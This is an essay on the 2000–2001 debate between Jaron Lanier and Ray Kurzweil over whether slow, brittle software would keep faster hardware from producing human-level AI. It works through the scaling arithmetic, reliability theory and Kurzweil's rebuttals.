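# The 2000 debate between Jaron Lanier and Ray Kurzweil over whether brittle software would hold AI back

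## What were Lanier and Kurzweil arguing about?

In 2000 and 2001, two American technologists, Jaron Lanier and Ray Kurzweil, argued in a series of essays over whether the rapid improvement of computer hardware would lead to machines as intelligent as people. Kurzweil expected such machines within about thirty years. Lanier agreed that chips would keep getting faster, but he thought software improved so slowly and broke so easily that faster chips would not be enough to produce such machines.

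### Moore's law, and why software has no equivalent

Both started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2000 people often used the term more loosely. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, took it to mean that computation gets roughly twice as fast for a given cost about every year and a half. Kurzweil, speaking on a panel published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), described it as exponential growth in the price-performance of computing, which is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. Both cared about price-performance rather than the number of transistors itself.

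A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at a regular interval, called its doubling time. With a doubling time of *T* years, it grows in *t* years by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*T*. Lanier guessed that a computer a million times faster than the one on his desk might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. This is consistent with a doubling time of eighteen months, because twenty doublings in thirty years give a factor of slightly more than a million. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, put the doubling time of processor price-performance at about one year, which would give a factor of a billion over thirty years. This thousandfold difference hardly affects their disagreement, because Lanier was willing to assume any hardware speed.

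Kurzweil told his fellow panellists that the chairman of Intel had just predicted the doubling would last another ten to twenty years, after which the smallest features on a chip would be only a few atoms wide. Kurzweil himself thought another technology would then replace chips and the growth would continue. He had plotted forty-nine calculating machines going back to 1900 and concluded that chips were only the latest of five technologies to follow the same trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

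Progress in software is much harder to graph than progress in hardware, which can be plotted as computations per dollar. A program can get better by running faster on the same machine, crashing less often, taking fewer people to write, or doing something no program did before, and these improvements don't have to happen together. A word processor can gain a hundred features and become slower. This is partly why Lanier and Kurzweil talked past each other in their essays. Lanier complained mostly about sluggishness and breakage, while Kurzweil focused in his reply on features, prices and how much a small team of programmers could now get done.

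### The two men in 2000

Lanier was a computer scientist and musician, about forty years old, and the public face of virtual reality. Harvey Blume, writing about the manifesto in The American Prospect, credited him with coining that term and launching VPL, the first company to try to build virtual reality. By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet in a shared simulated space over the internet. He took care to say that he was not an enemy of computers, and he called his essay half a manifesto because the missing half would have praised the parts of computer culture he liked.

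Kurzweil was an inventor. Introducing him at the *Information Technology Symposium*, the journalist Jacob Weisberg credited him with the first machine to read print aloud to the blind and the first text-to-speech synthesizer. His technical field was pattern recognition, which includes tasks like identifying spoken words, and he had been writing software for forty years. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made him a target. It forecast that computers would overtake human intelligence during the coming century and that people would merge with them. In 2001 Kurzweil restated his dates, predicting that a thousand dollars would buy hardware with the capacity of a human brain by 2020, that the software to match would take until around 2030, and that machine intelligence would dominate the biological kind by perhaps 2040 or 2050.

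Little of the artificial intelligence that existed in 2000 resembled this future. Each program did a single job, and Kurzweil's own list of successes included evaluating electrocardiograms, examining images of blood cells, guiding cruise missiles and routing email. Lanier thought the field kept selling the same poorly designed software under new names, "expert systems" a generation earlier and "intelligent agents" in 2000.

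### The quarrel over Kurzweil's book

Bill Joy reacted before Lanier did, in a long essay that the magazine *Wired* ran in April 2000. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In the essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle argue in a hotel bar about whether robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book. Joy saw it as describing a utopia in which people gained near immortality by becoming one with their machines, and he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

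Joy had assumed that Moore's law would run into physical limits around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, changed his mind, and he now expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030. Lanier used the same factor and nearly the same date. Joy most feared technologies that could copy themselves: engineered organisms, microscopic machines and intelligent robots. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should agree not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge at all.

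Oddly, Joy's essay shows that he had as low an opinion of software as Lanier did. Joy wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, that they were "not nearly there yet", and that he had never once felt he was designing an intelligent machine. But he thought the prospect of human-level computing power in thirty years was reason enough to worry about intelligent robots, and that the unreliability was a further reason to expect things to go badly. Lanier thought the same unreliability meant that the robots wouldn't come. He joked that if a race of superintelligent machines ever turned on humanity, "our dear old species will likely be saved by a Windows crash". Damien Cave's profile of him that year, *Artificial Stupidity*, had a headline that described computers as too dumb to take over the world.

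On 1 April 2000 Joy and Kurzweil met again, this time at a Stanford University symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised it. The webcast's description, which the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* reproduced, linked the event to Kurzweil's book and to another from 1999 by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil and Moravec both spoke, as did Joy, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, and John Holland and John Koza, two computer scientists who worked on programs that improve by a kind of artificial evolution. Kelly later insisted, in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, that the question was serious.

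The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, written by an audience member four days after the event, describes an overflow crowd of 700 to 800. It also reports that Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel with speakers who already thought machine minds were possible, so that they would not spend the afternoon debating whether a computer could ever be conscious. Joy was the dissenter. Kurzweil teased him with a fake press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development for fear of the consequences, but conceded near the end that some caution was probably wise.

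Holland's remarks matter most for the later argument. Moravec, in the attendee's paraphrase, thought intelligent robots were only a matter of getting through a barrier of processing speed. Holland was less optimistic, even though he had invented the genetic algorithm, a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones and recombines them. According to SpaceDaily, his reason was that a genetic algorithm needs a fitness test to decide which candidates survive, and nobody knew how to write one for intelligence. Human beings had evolved to survive, and intelligence was one of many traits that helped. "We don't understand enough about how our own human software works", Holland said, to come close to copying it. He also observed that progress in software had not followed Moore's law. These remarks outlined Lanier's thesis about five months early, and they came from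 someone whose own methods were among the main hopes for getting round the software problem. They were an expert's judgement of the field at the time, and Holland offered no measurement to support them.

### Lanier's six beliefs

Lanier called the outlook he was attacking "cybernetic totalism". Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback, as in a thermostat, and he accepted it as one way of seeing things but objected to people who treated it as the only way. He said cybernetic totalists believe that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, that people are nothing more than such patterns, that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant, and that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture. In his account, they also believe that Moore's law will speed up gains in the quality of information systems as well as their quantity, and that biology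 and physics will merge with computer science until at some moment, maybe around 2020, computers overwhelm everything else on Earth, including people.

The first four beliefs are largely philosophical, and Lanier and Kurzweil did not always disagree about them. Kurzweil agreed with Lanier about subjective experience, for instance. Their disagreement over the fifth belief is factual. The sixth depends heavily on the fifth, since computers that get faster without becoming more capable could not take over. Lanier suspected that believers in the takeover had confused the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which "behave differently", and he asked readers to judge that point separately from his more provocative views.

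Blume thought readers had been only too willing to do so. He valued the essay mainly for its warning against any theory that claims to explain everything, and he complained that respondents had ignored this warning to haggle over practical matters. He may well be right about what Lanier cared about most, but the practical matters are the ones we can judge better after twenty-six years.

### The order of the texts

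The manifesto first appeared in September 2000 on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman published scientists and technologists and invited others to respond. Edge's page now carries the date 10 November 2000, but that cannot be when it was first published, because Leitl (2000), *Lanier's losing his edge?*, copied the text from Edge to a mailing list on 29 September, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had published a comment on it four days earlier. A reprint on Kurzweil's website, Lanier (2000), *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"*, is also dated September. Its wording of the fifth belief is a little stronger, with Moore's law "inexorably" accelerating both quality and quantity.

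While Lanier was writing his answers to the Edge respondents, he and Kurzweil happened to speak one after the other at an event in Atlanta. This led to a short essay dated 20 November, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (Lanier, 2000), which argued that although computers were getting bigger and faster, computer science was not necessarily improving exponentially too. A version of the manifesto reached a much larger readership in *Wired* in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*. Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008) gives its subtitle there as "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines". Kurzweil answered both the manifesto and the postscript in "One Half of an Argument", published on Edge on 29 July 2001. He protested that Lanier had picked up only half of what he said in Atlanta and had left out his main thesis, about where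 the software of intelligence would come from.

### Two questions

Lanier himself posed one of the two questions: is software unwieldy only because the people who write it make mistakes, or is the difficulty intrinsic to software? He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts of Kurzweil and his allies had any credibility at all. He leaned towards "intrinsic", but less confidently than the jokes suggest. He claimed only "some metaphorical support" for the possibility, based on a comparison with the slowness of biological evolution.

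The other question is whether artificial intelligence depends on fixing brittle software. Lanier mostly assumed, rather than argued, that it does. He wrote that before computers could design their own successors, someone would have to write the software that started the process, and humans had given no evidence that they could. He dismissed the hope that programs might evolve without an author because a decade of results had been disappointing, which left the task to programmers working more or less as they always had.

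Kurzweil answered no to both questions. He said that software was also improving exponentially, but with a longer doubling time, and that the design for machine intelligence would come from studying the brain, while self-organising methods would work out much of the detail.

Lanier's argument required both that software would stay bad and that bad software would prevent AI. Kurzweil could be badly wrong about ordinary software and still be right that intelligent machines would arrive, provided that they did not have to be written the way an operating system is. Even abundant evidence that word processors still crash supports only the first of Lanier's claims.

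## Why did Lanier think software would fall behind hardware?

Lanier began his case that software would stay bad with what he called a "reverse Moore's Law". As processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, he wrote, software grows slower and more bloated until it has used up the gain. He admitted that this wasn't entirely fair, since speech recognition and language translation had improved and programmers were learning to run larger databases and networks. But he complained that the core techniques of software had not kept up with hardware.

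Lanier seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with these exceptions. Two of them, speech recognition and translation, came from AI, the field he expected bad software to hold back. The speech recognisers of 2000 also worked by fitting statistical models to recordings of people talking, rather than by following a rule that a programmer had written for each word. Lanier didn't ask why these programs had improved when others hadn't. He used mathematics, personal experience and analogy to explain why the rest of software disappointed.

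### Work that grows faster than the data

The mathematical part is about how a program's running time grows with the amount of data. A program that looks at each item once takes twice as long when there are twice as many items. A program that compares every item with every other takes four times as long, because *n* items form about *n*²/2 pairs. A good sorting method falls in between, taking time proportional to *n* log *n*, which for large *n* grows only slightly faster than *n*. Computer scientists use the term "superlinear scaling" for any growth that is faster than proportional.

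Lanier connected this with Moore's law by pointing out that the progress behind faster processors also produces larger disks and networks. People therefore give their faster computers more to do. If processors double in speed every eighteen months, they become about a hundred times faster in ten years. The table below shows what happens to a job that takes one hour for ten million words.

| Running time grows as | Effect of doubling the data | The one-hour job after ten years, if data and processor speed both grow 100-fold | Data growth that would make the job last eight hours on the faster processor |
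|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 2 times as long | 1 hour | 800-fold |
| *n* log *n* | 2.1 times as long | 1.3 hours | about 570-fold |
| *n*² | 4 times as long | 100 hours | about 28-fold |

Lanier was clearly right about programs in the bottom row, which fall further behind hardware every year. But he claimed more generally that doubling the size of a problem usually makes it take "a lot more than twice as long", and that surprisingly few of the most essential algorithms are linear. Sorting isn't linear, but over a decade in which the data grew a hundredfold, this adds only about 30% to the time a linear algorithm would take. Programmers can also sometimes replace a slow algorithm with a better one, which moves a job up the table. Superlinear scaling therefore supports Lanier's argument for some programs, but only weakly for software in general.

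### The indexing program

For readers new to the subject, Lanier gave an example from his own laptops. Around 1990, he had a program that indexed all his files so that he could search them by content. Indexing took about an hour. His laptop in 2000 was far faster and had much more capacity, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

Suppose that a night is eight hours and that the processor limited the speed of indexing. The new processor was about a hundred times as fast as the old one, so in eight hours it did 800 times the work that the old one did in an hour. According to the table's last column, Lanier would have needed about 570 times as much text if the running time grew as *n* log *n*, or 28 times as much if it grew as *n*². Building an index mostly involves sorting words, so *n* log *n* is the more realistic case. But laptop disks typically grew by a factor of only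 a few hundred over the 1990s, from some tens of megabytes to several gigabytes, and much of the new space went to programs, pictures and sound, which contain few words to index. So a slow processor probably wasn't the whole explanation.

The disk is a more likely cause. An indexing program has to open and read every file, and a faster processor doesn't help while it waits for the disk. In *The Five-Minute Rule Ten Years Later*, Gray and Graefe (1997) reported that disk access speed had improved tenfold over twenty years, while disk capacity had grown a hundredfold. Reading a full disk therefore took ten times as long as it had twenty years earlier. At that ratio, an indexing job that once took an hour would take ten, even if the software weren't brittle.

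However, Lanier's interval was ten years, not twenty. If the tenfold gap over twenty years opened at a steady rate, it would be roughly threefold over ten, and his hour would become a little over three. But capacity grew faster than that average in the 1990s. A laptop disk that went from tens of megabytes to several gigabytes grew a hundredfold within the decade, and if its speed rose tenfold in the same time, his hour would become ten.

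Engineers knew about this imbalance and how to design around it. Gray and Shenoy (2000), in *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering*, advised using storage for caches, which are copies of data kept where a computer can reach them quickly, to save disk bandwidth (the rate at which data comes off the disk). They also found that the computer architect Gene Amdahl's rules for balancing the parts of a computer needed only slight revision after thirty-five years, mostly to account for machines using more memory.

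Lanier himself said that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk interfaces. He compared the result to a traffic jam, adding that trips through Manhattan had been quicker in the days of horses. His general point is correct: when the parts of a system improve at different rates, the part that lags limits the whole system. The laptop story illustrates this well, but it is one man's recollection, without file counts or timings, so the arithmetic can only show which explanations are possible. The story also doesn't show that the computer had become worse at indexing. If the new laptop handled a hundred times the data in ten times the time, it was indexing data ten times faster than the old one.

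### Brittleness and hurried programmers

Lanier thought brittleness was a primary reason for software's troubles. Software, he wrote, "breaks before it bends", and so "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". One wrong character can stop a program from running, while a bridge can still carry traffic with a loose bolt. He expected the problem to get worse as programs grew, because more of their code would be legacy code and more effort would go into subtle incompatibilities between pieces originally written for different purposes.

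Lanier didn't calculate how quickly possible clashes increase as software grows. In the worst case, any piece of software can interfere with any other. Ten pieces then form 45 pairs that could clash, and a hundred form 4,950, so a system ten times larger has 110 times as many possible clashes. Programmers try to limit these by dividing large systems into modules with narrow connections. How brittle large systems become in practice depends on how well this works, which Lanier didn't discuss.

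Lanier gave two examples. He had hated the operating system Unix in the 1970s, and he was dismayed that the industry's great hope in 2000 was Linux, which he regarded as the same thing under a new name. Lock-in would explain why Unix lasted, but so would a good design, so the example is weak evidence for lock-in. His other example was a forecast about biotechnology, where firms and laboratories were building useful databases and modelling programs in isolation from one another. Each tool was built as if everything else would conform to it, and Lanier predicted that for decades "sleep-deprived individual human researchers" would carry data from one to the next.

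Of his points, I think the one about programmers' working conditions best explains why bad software might persist even though everybody complains about it.

Planning ahead takes a programmer time now and benefits whoever has to change the program later, so each programmer tends to take shortcuts that leave the code more brittle for the next. Moore's law adds to the pressure because companies want new versions quickly to make use of faster processors. Lanier suspected that the same thing might happen "even if non-human agents were writing the code". His argument is about incentives and doesn't assume that programmers are careless or stupid. However, it doesn't show that the difficulty is intrinsic to software, since a customer willing to pay for careful work could change the incentives.

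Lanier's pessimism also came from personal experience. He told Cave that he had spent much of his twenties trying to make software that wasn't brittle, and had believed he could, but "I ultimately didn't pull it off". Cave added that Lanier's own virtual-reality software often crashed. One able person's failure is weak evidence about what is possible, but it helps explain why he had so little patience with colleagues who expected faster chips to solve the problem.

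### Fast layers and slow layers

Some of those colleagues accepted that the underlying operating system might be old and clumsy, but thought that one fast-improving program on top of it would be enough. Lanier described their hope as a neural network that runs on Linux and grows with Moore's law until it has "a moment of insight" and rewrites its own operating system.

Lanier replied that software and living things both build up in layers that change at different speeds. An operating system changes slowly, which gives applications a stable base and lets them change quickly, and browsers do the same for web pages. In every example he knew, though, a layer that could change fast couldn't change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug but would take a long time to evolve into owls. A programmer could quickly write a new Java applet (a small program that ran inside a web page),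 but it would look much like other quickly written applets. He thought the slow layers usually determined the character and potential of the whole system.

Lanier was generalising from a handful of cases, and he said only that the trade-off "might be" inherent. The applets are a poor example, because Java's designers deliberately restricted them so that a web page could not damage the computer displaying it. His example of the human mind, with nature as the slow layer and nurture as the fast one, is a bigger problem for his argument. What people learn from one another has taken them from stone tools to computers while their genes have changed very little, so the fast layer has produced a very large change. Lanier observed in the same essay that people invented the wheel, which evolution never did.

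It also isn't clear why the neural network would have to rewrite Linux. An operating system affects how fast and reliably a program runs and what it can access, but a program can do something new without changing the operating system. Lanier's argument needs a reason why intelligence in particular would require such changes, and he didn't give one.

### Evolution as a programmer

Lanier enjoyed taking part in research on programs that evolve and thought some of its results impressive, but he saw nothing in it that would make software in general better. He concluded, "So, while I love Darwin, I won't count on him to write code."

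Besides this track record, Lanier had a theoretical reason. He wrote that evolution is brilliant at optimising but stupid at strategising. It works by small changes that must each survive on their own merits, so it can get stuck with a design that is better than any slight variation but much worse than something quite different. He used this to explain why evolution had not produced the wheel. He also raised the possibility that human reasoning does something no Darwinian account had yet captured.

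Dan Fabulich (2000), replying to Leitl on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical technology, agreed that he wouldn't count on Darwinian evolution. But he expected some more complex algorithm to do the job, because creativity happens within the laws of physics and a sufficiently powerful computer could simulate those. He also agreed that faster hardware was not yet improving software quality, but thought it would start to once computers held minds equal to human ones, since more computing power would then mean more or faster minds working on improvements. His account of what might happen after human-level AI arrives is coherent, but he doesn't explain how anyone would write the software to get there, which was Lanier's question.

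Fabulich was more effective on a smaller matter. Lanier had blamed belief in AI for irritating software, such as the Microsoft Word features that guess what a user means to type. Fabulich sarcastically cited Google, which people liked and which also tried to guess what they wanted.

Lanier then used evolution differently, to suggest that slowness might be built into every complex system. If we think of species as programs, he wrote, nature has a software crisis too. Evolution has improved its own methods, for example by introducing sex, but has never found a way to produce large changes quickly. He guessed that the reason was the time it takes to search the vast number of possible variations for the few that work. Parts of the system can change quickly, as antibiotic resistance shows, so he attributed the slowness to the system as a whole.

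Lanier offered the comparison with evolution only as a metaphor, but it is a weak argument about software. Evolution tries variations blindly, while a programmer can work out in advance that most of them would fail. Lanier had just spent several pages insisting that evolution and thought differ in a similar way. If they do, the slowness of evolution is a poor guide to how fast thought can proceed.

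### "It never will"

Lanier concluded that he saw "no evidence that Moore's Law is steep enough to outrun all these problems" without further intellectual achievements that nobody had foreseen, which left open the possibility that such achievements would come. A much blunter version has also circulated, "Code can't keep up with processing power now, and it never will", but this is Damien Cave's summary of Lanier's view. The sentence appears outside quotation marks in Cave's article, and the next words quoted from Lanier are "Software is brittle".

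The line is older than the March 2001 date on the copy in the *Northern California Bohemian*, which reprinted Cave's article from the online magazine *Salon*. A blogger linked to the article on 4 October 2000 and described it as a few days old, and the website Techdirt recommended it the week after the manifesto came out.

Cave had some grounds for his summary. In the manifesto, Lanier also calls it "essentially impossible" to get computers to do complex tasks in a reliable but modifiable way without crashes or security breaches, though he adds that we can approximate this goal at great expense. He also says that computers won't become superintelligent engineers, but only if the last fifty years of software are a guide to the next fifty. Lanier was making a forecast from past experience, and the word "never" in Cave's summary makes it sound like a law.

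### Dyson's reply

Edge published responses from more than a dozen people, several of whom focused more on the philosophy than on the software. Rodney Brooks, who directed the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, told Lanier to give up the idea that people differ from machines in some ineffable way, and Kevin Kelly defended the habit of imagining things as computer code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Lanier's targets, saw a tension in the essay between treating the cybernetic totalists' goal as impossible and treating it as something people should resist because it might succeed. He thought the best reading was that the goal was impossible, but that pursuing it would create something else that was bad. Du Pasquier (2002) quoted him telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism".

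The historian of technology George Dyson answered Lanier's argument about software. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, passed on most of his reply to a mailing list for humanities scholars. Dyson accepted that the world's code was lousy but thought this was good news, and wrote "Let us praise sloppy instructions". In an ordinary computer, an instruction finds data by its exact address, so a slightly wrong address is useless. Molecules in a living cell find one another by matching shapes, and an approximate match will often do. Dyson believed that crashing programs and outdated operating systems were pushing software towards this more forgiving method.

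For support, Dyson cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Dyson said it makes no difference whether the unreliable parts are hardware or code.

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, supposed that each component fails with a small probability ε every time it operates, independently of all the others. Build three copies of a machine, give them the same input, and let a voting component pass on the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two of the three are wrong together with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting component can fail too, so the final answer is wrong with probability

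ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the copies are wrong 10% of the time and the voter fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong less than 4% of the time. Voting helps only if the components are fairly good. If the voter's failure rate, ε, is one-sixth or more, the output's error rate approaches 50% as voting is repeated.

This reliability requires many extra components. Von Neumann's first construction roughly tripled the number of components with each step of a calculation, and he calculated that 160 steps would need more components than there are electrons in the universe. His more efficient design replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. A signal counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the wires carry it and as "no" if at most 7% do. With components that fail once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 less than once in a billion. A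 computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical for the technology of 1952, but not unreasonable for a nervous system.

All of these figures assume that components fail independently, which von Neumann admitted was unrealistic even for hardware. The assumption is much less realistic for software. Worn-out tubes fail at random, but three copies of the same faulty program, given the same input, will all produce the same wrong answer, so voting can't catch the error. Voting helps only if different programs do the same job, which engineers call N-version programming, and if their programmers happened to make different mistakes.

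In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the hope that separately written programs would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote twenty-seven programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily. Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But different programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight of the twenty-seven failed. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people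 working separately tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

So Dyson's inference from faulty hardware to faulty code doesn't hold as he stated it. Voting among different programs can still catch the mistakes they don't share, and unreliable code may well push engineers to design systems that tolerate faults, but someone has to build in that tolerance deliberately. Cost was also an obstacle for a long time, because *N* versions of a program cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) notes that language models have now made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many versions again. How much reliability they gain will depend on how often the models make the same mistakes.

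## How did Kurzweil answer him?

By July 2001 Kurzweil had two attacks to answer. Lanier's manifesto was mostly about software, while the postscript he wrote after the two men spoke in Atlanta was about Kurzweil's habit of forecasting from curves. Kurzweil defended his curves, then argued that ordinary software was better than Lanier claimed and that intelligent machines need not come from ordinary programming.

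### Dinosaurs and S-curves

In Atlanta, Kurzweil had shown many slides of exponential growth. One curve began with the Cambrian explosion, over 500 million years ago, when most of the main animal groups appeared, and ended with modern technology. Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could do the same with space exploration, he wrote, by starting with Sputnik, then adding Apollo and the space shuttle, and ending with the recent failures on Mars. That curve would show space exploration winding down. Lanier didn't believe this forecast, but he thought it used essentially the same kind of reasoning as Kurzweil's.

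Lanier also argued that a real exponential trend can stop. Dinosaurs competed to be bigger, probably at an accelerating rate, and a "Kurzweilosaurus" would have predicted descendants tall enough to touch the moon. His best example, though, was a trend that continued without producing the predicted result. In 1966, *Time* magazine forecast that by 2000 machines would do all the work and every American would live on a monthly cheque. Technology and productivity did keep growing exponentially, Lanier noted, but people still had jobs in 2000. He expected predictions of machine intelligence based on faster chips to fail in the same way.

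Kurzweil replied that a larger body may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computation is always an advantage. On the choice of points for his graph, he asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from 1901 had better price-performance than one from 2001. He said that adding more machines only made the trend clearer.

This is a good answer for computer hardware, but Lanier had never doubted that trend. Lanier's complaint applies much better to the history of life, where somebody has to decide which events count as milestones. People know recent events in more detail than remote ones, so any list of milestones will tend to bunch up towards the present. Kurzweil responded by listing the milestones again, from the billions of years that life took over its first steps to the few years in which the World Wide Web appeared. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is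 Near'*, which discusses his 2005 book, similarly complains that he didn't mention the many technologies that broke his law.

Kurzweil explained the continued improvement of computing as a series of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then very fast, and then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential. As the limit approaches, they have more reason to look for a replacement, which starts a new S-curve. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and then transistors replaced them. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips in the same way. Many such curves joined end to end look like one long exponential.

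A strong reason to look for a replacement doesn't guarantee that one exists. Kurzweil admitted that transport had levelled off. Lanier blamed lock-in to cars and motorways, but Kurzweil thought people needed less transport now that they could communicate so well. He added that lock-in hadn't stopped the internet from expanding, even though the internet also depends on enormous infrastructure. But people can keep building more of a locked-in design, because lock-in only stops them from replacing it. And if Kurzweil can explain any stalled technology by saying that people stopped needing it, his theory can't predict which technologies will stall.

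Kurzweil also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he took from his colleague Lucas Hendrich. He argued that people who spend their days on the difficulties of a problem tend to underestimate how fast the whole field is moving. His example was biochemists in 1985 who had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and didn't believe that anyone could read all of it in fifteen years. At a constant rate, the job would have taken them ten thousand years. But if their output doubled every year, they would have read 2ⁿ − 1 ten-thousandths after *n* years, and would have finished during the fourteenth. Scientists announced a working draft in 2000. The example shows that a specialist's sense of difficulty can be badly wrong when a task consists of doing the same thing many more times. The dispute was over whether writing software is such a task.

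### His defence of ordinary software

Kurzweil said he didn't want to defend all software, any more than he would call all people wonderful. But he thought Lanier was romanticising the past. Lanier had complained that computers responded more slowly to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier, and Kurzweil invited him to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old machine. He blamed the delays on users, who kept wanting more functions. If they settled for the functions they had, he said, faster chips would soon remove the delays.

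Kurzweil's reply concedes much of what Lanier had observed. Both men thought software used up whatever the hardware provided, and Kurzweil added that users got something in return. But users didn't always want what they got. Lanier said no Microsoft engineer he had met could completely turn off Word's guessing features on his computer, and it is hard to attribute a feature like that to user demand.

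Kurzweil cited speech recognition as evidence of progress. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training on the user's voice and required the user to pause between words. In 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training, could follow continuous speech and was much more accurate. Vocabulary per dollar therefore grew ten-thousandfold in sixteen years, doubling about every fourteen months, nearly as fast as Kurzweil's figure for hardware.

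But this comparison doesn't isolate progress in software. The later program ran on a much faster computer, and a company that sells many copies can charge little for each, however much the program cost to write. Lanier had also allowed speech recognition as one of his exceptions. Because it learned from recordings, it is better evidence for Kurzweil's self-organising methods than for hand-coded software.

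Kurzweil cited the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care as examples of reliable software. He said he knew of no crash that automated landing software had caused. He was replying to Lanier's "essentially impossible" remark, but he left out Lanier's next sentence, which allowed for something close to reliability at great expense. Landing software is expensive, and its makers can't change it casually because they have to show again that it is safe. Even a perfect safety record would therefore be consistent with what Lanier wrote. To contradict him, Kurzweil needed an example of reliability becoming cheap, or of a complex program that stayed reliable through frequent changes.

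### Programmers against processors

Kurzweil then estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years. As evidence, he said that three or four of his people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more twenty-five years earlier.

The anecdote fits the estimate fairly well. A dozen people working for a year is 144 person-months. If "a few months" was three months and the new team had three people, the same work now took 9 person-months, a sixteenfold improvement. If it was four months and the team had four people, the work took 16 person-months, a ninefold improvement. Over twenty-five years, these gains correspond to doubling times of about six and eight years. A doubling time of exactly six years would give an eighteenfold improvement, which the anecdote would match if the old team was somewhat larger than a dozen or took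 somewhat longer than a year.

But Kurzweil was comparing his own teams from memory, and he himself judged their objectives "comparable". More importantly, his comparison has only two points. Productivity that rises from 1 to 16 in twenty-five years could have doubled every six years, risen by the same amount each year, or jumped once when better programming languages arrived. Two points can't show that growth is exponential, so his claim of "exponentially" growing productivity has much less support for software than for hardware, where he graphed forty-nine machines.

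But suppose he was right. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil explained his one-year doubling time for hardware by saying that every two years engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip and make them run twice as fast, which quadruples computing power. The table compares that doubling time with his figure for programmers and with the eighteen months Lanier assumed for hardware.

| Years from 2001 | Programmers' productivity, doubling every six years | Hardware, doubling every eighteen months (Lanier) | Hardware, doubling every year (Kurzweil) |
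|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 20 | 10 times | 10,000 times | 1 million times |
| 30 | 32 times | 1 million times | 1 billion times |

On Kurzweil's figures, hardware becomes a thousand times better in ten years, while programmers need sixty years to become a thousand times more productive. After thirty years, hardware has improved over thirty million times as much as programmers' productivity, or about thirty thousand times as much with Lanier's slower rate of hardware improvement. These ratios don't mean that software becomes thirty million times worse, because hardware performance and programmers' productivity are different measures.

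Kurzweil presented the six-year figure as a rebuttal because it meant that software was growing exponentially. But Lanier had said that software wasn't keeping up with hardware, and Kurzweil's own numbers support this. Kurzweil also didn't expect the gap to close. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times as much computation as when he was a student at MIT, and that the next billionfold gain would take only twenty-five years. So if machine intelligence was to arrive by about 2030, it couldn't depend on programmers keeping pace with hardware.

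### Copying the brain

Lanier had written that his opponents relied on a "Deus ex Machina", a god who arrives at the end of the play to solve everything, and that this god "has a beard". He meant Darwin, because he thought they expected evolution to produce the software. But Kurzweil agreed with him that nobody could simply set up a huge evolutionary program and wait for intelligence to appear, because the program would get stuck on a mediocre design. Kurzweil also rejected writing intelligence down piece by piece, as the CYC project was trying to do by entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lanier's criticism of evolutionary programming was a good one, but it didn't apply to Kurzweil, who expected the software to come from a different source.

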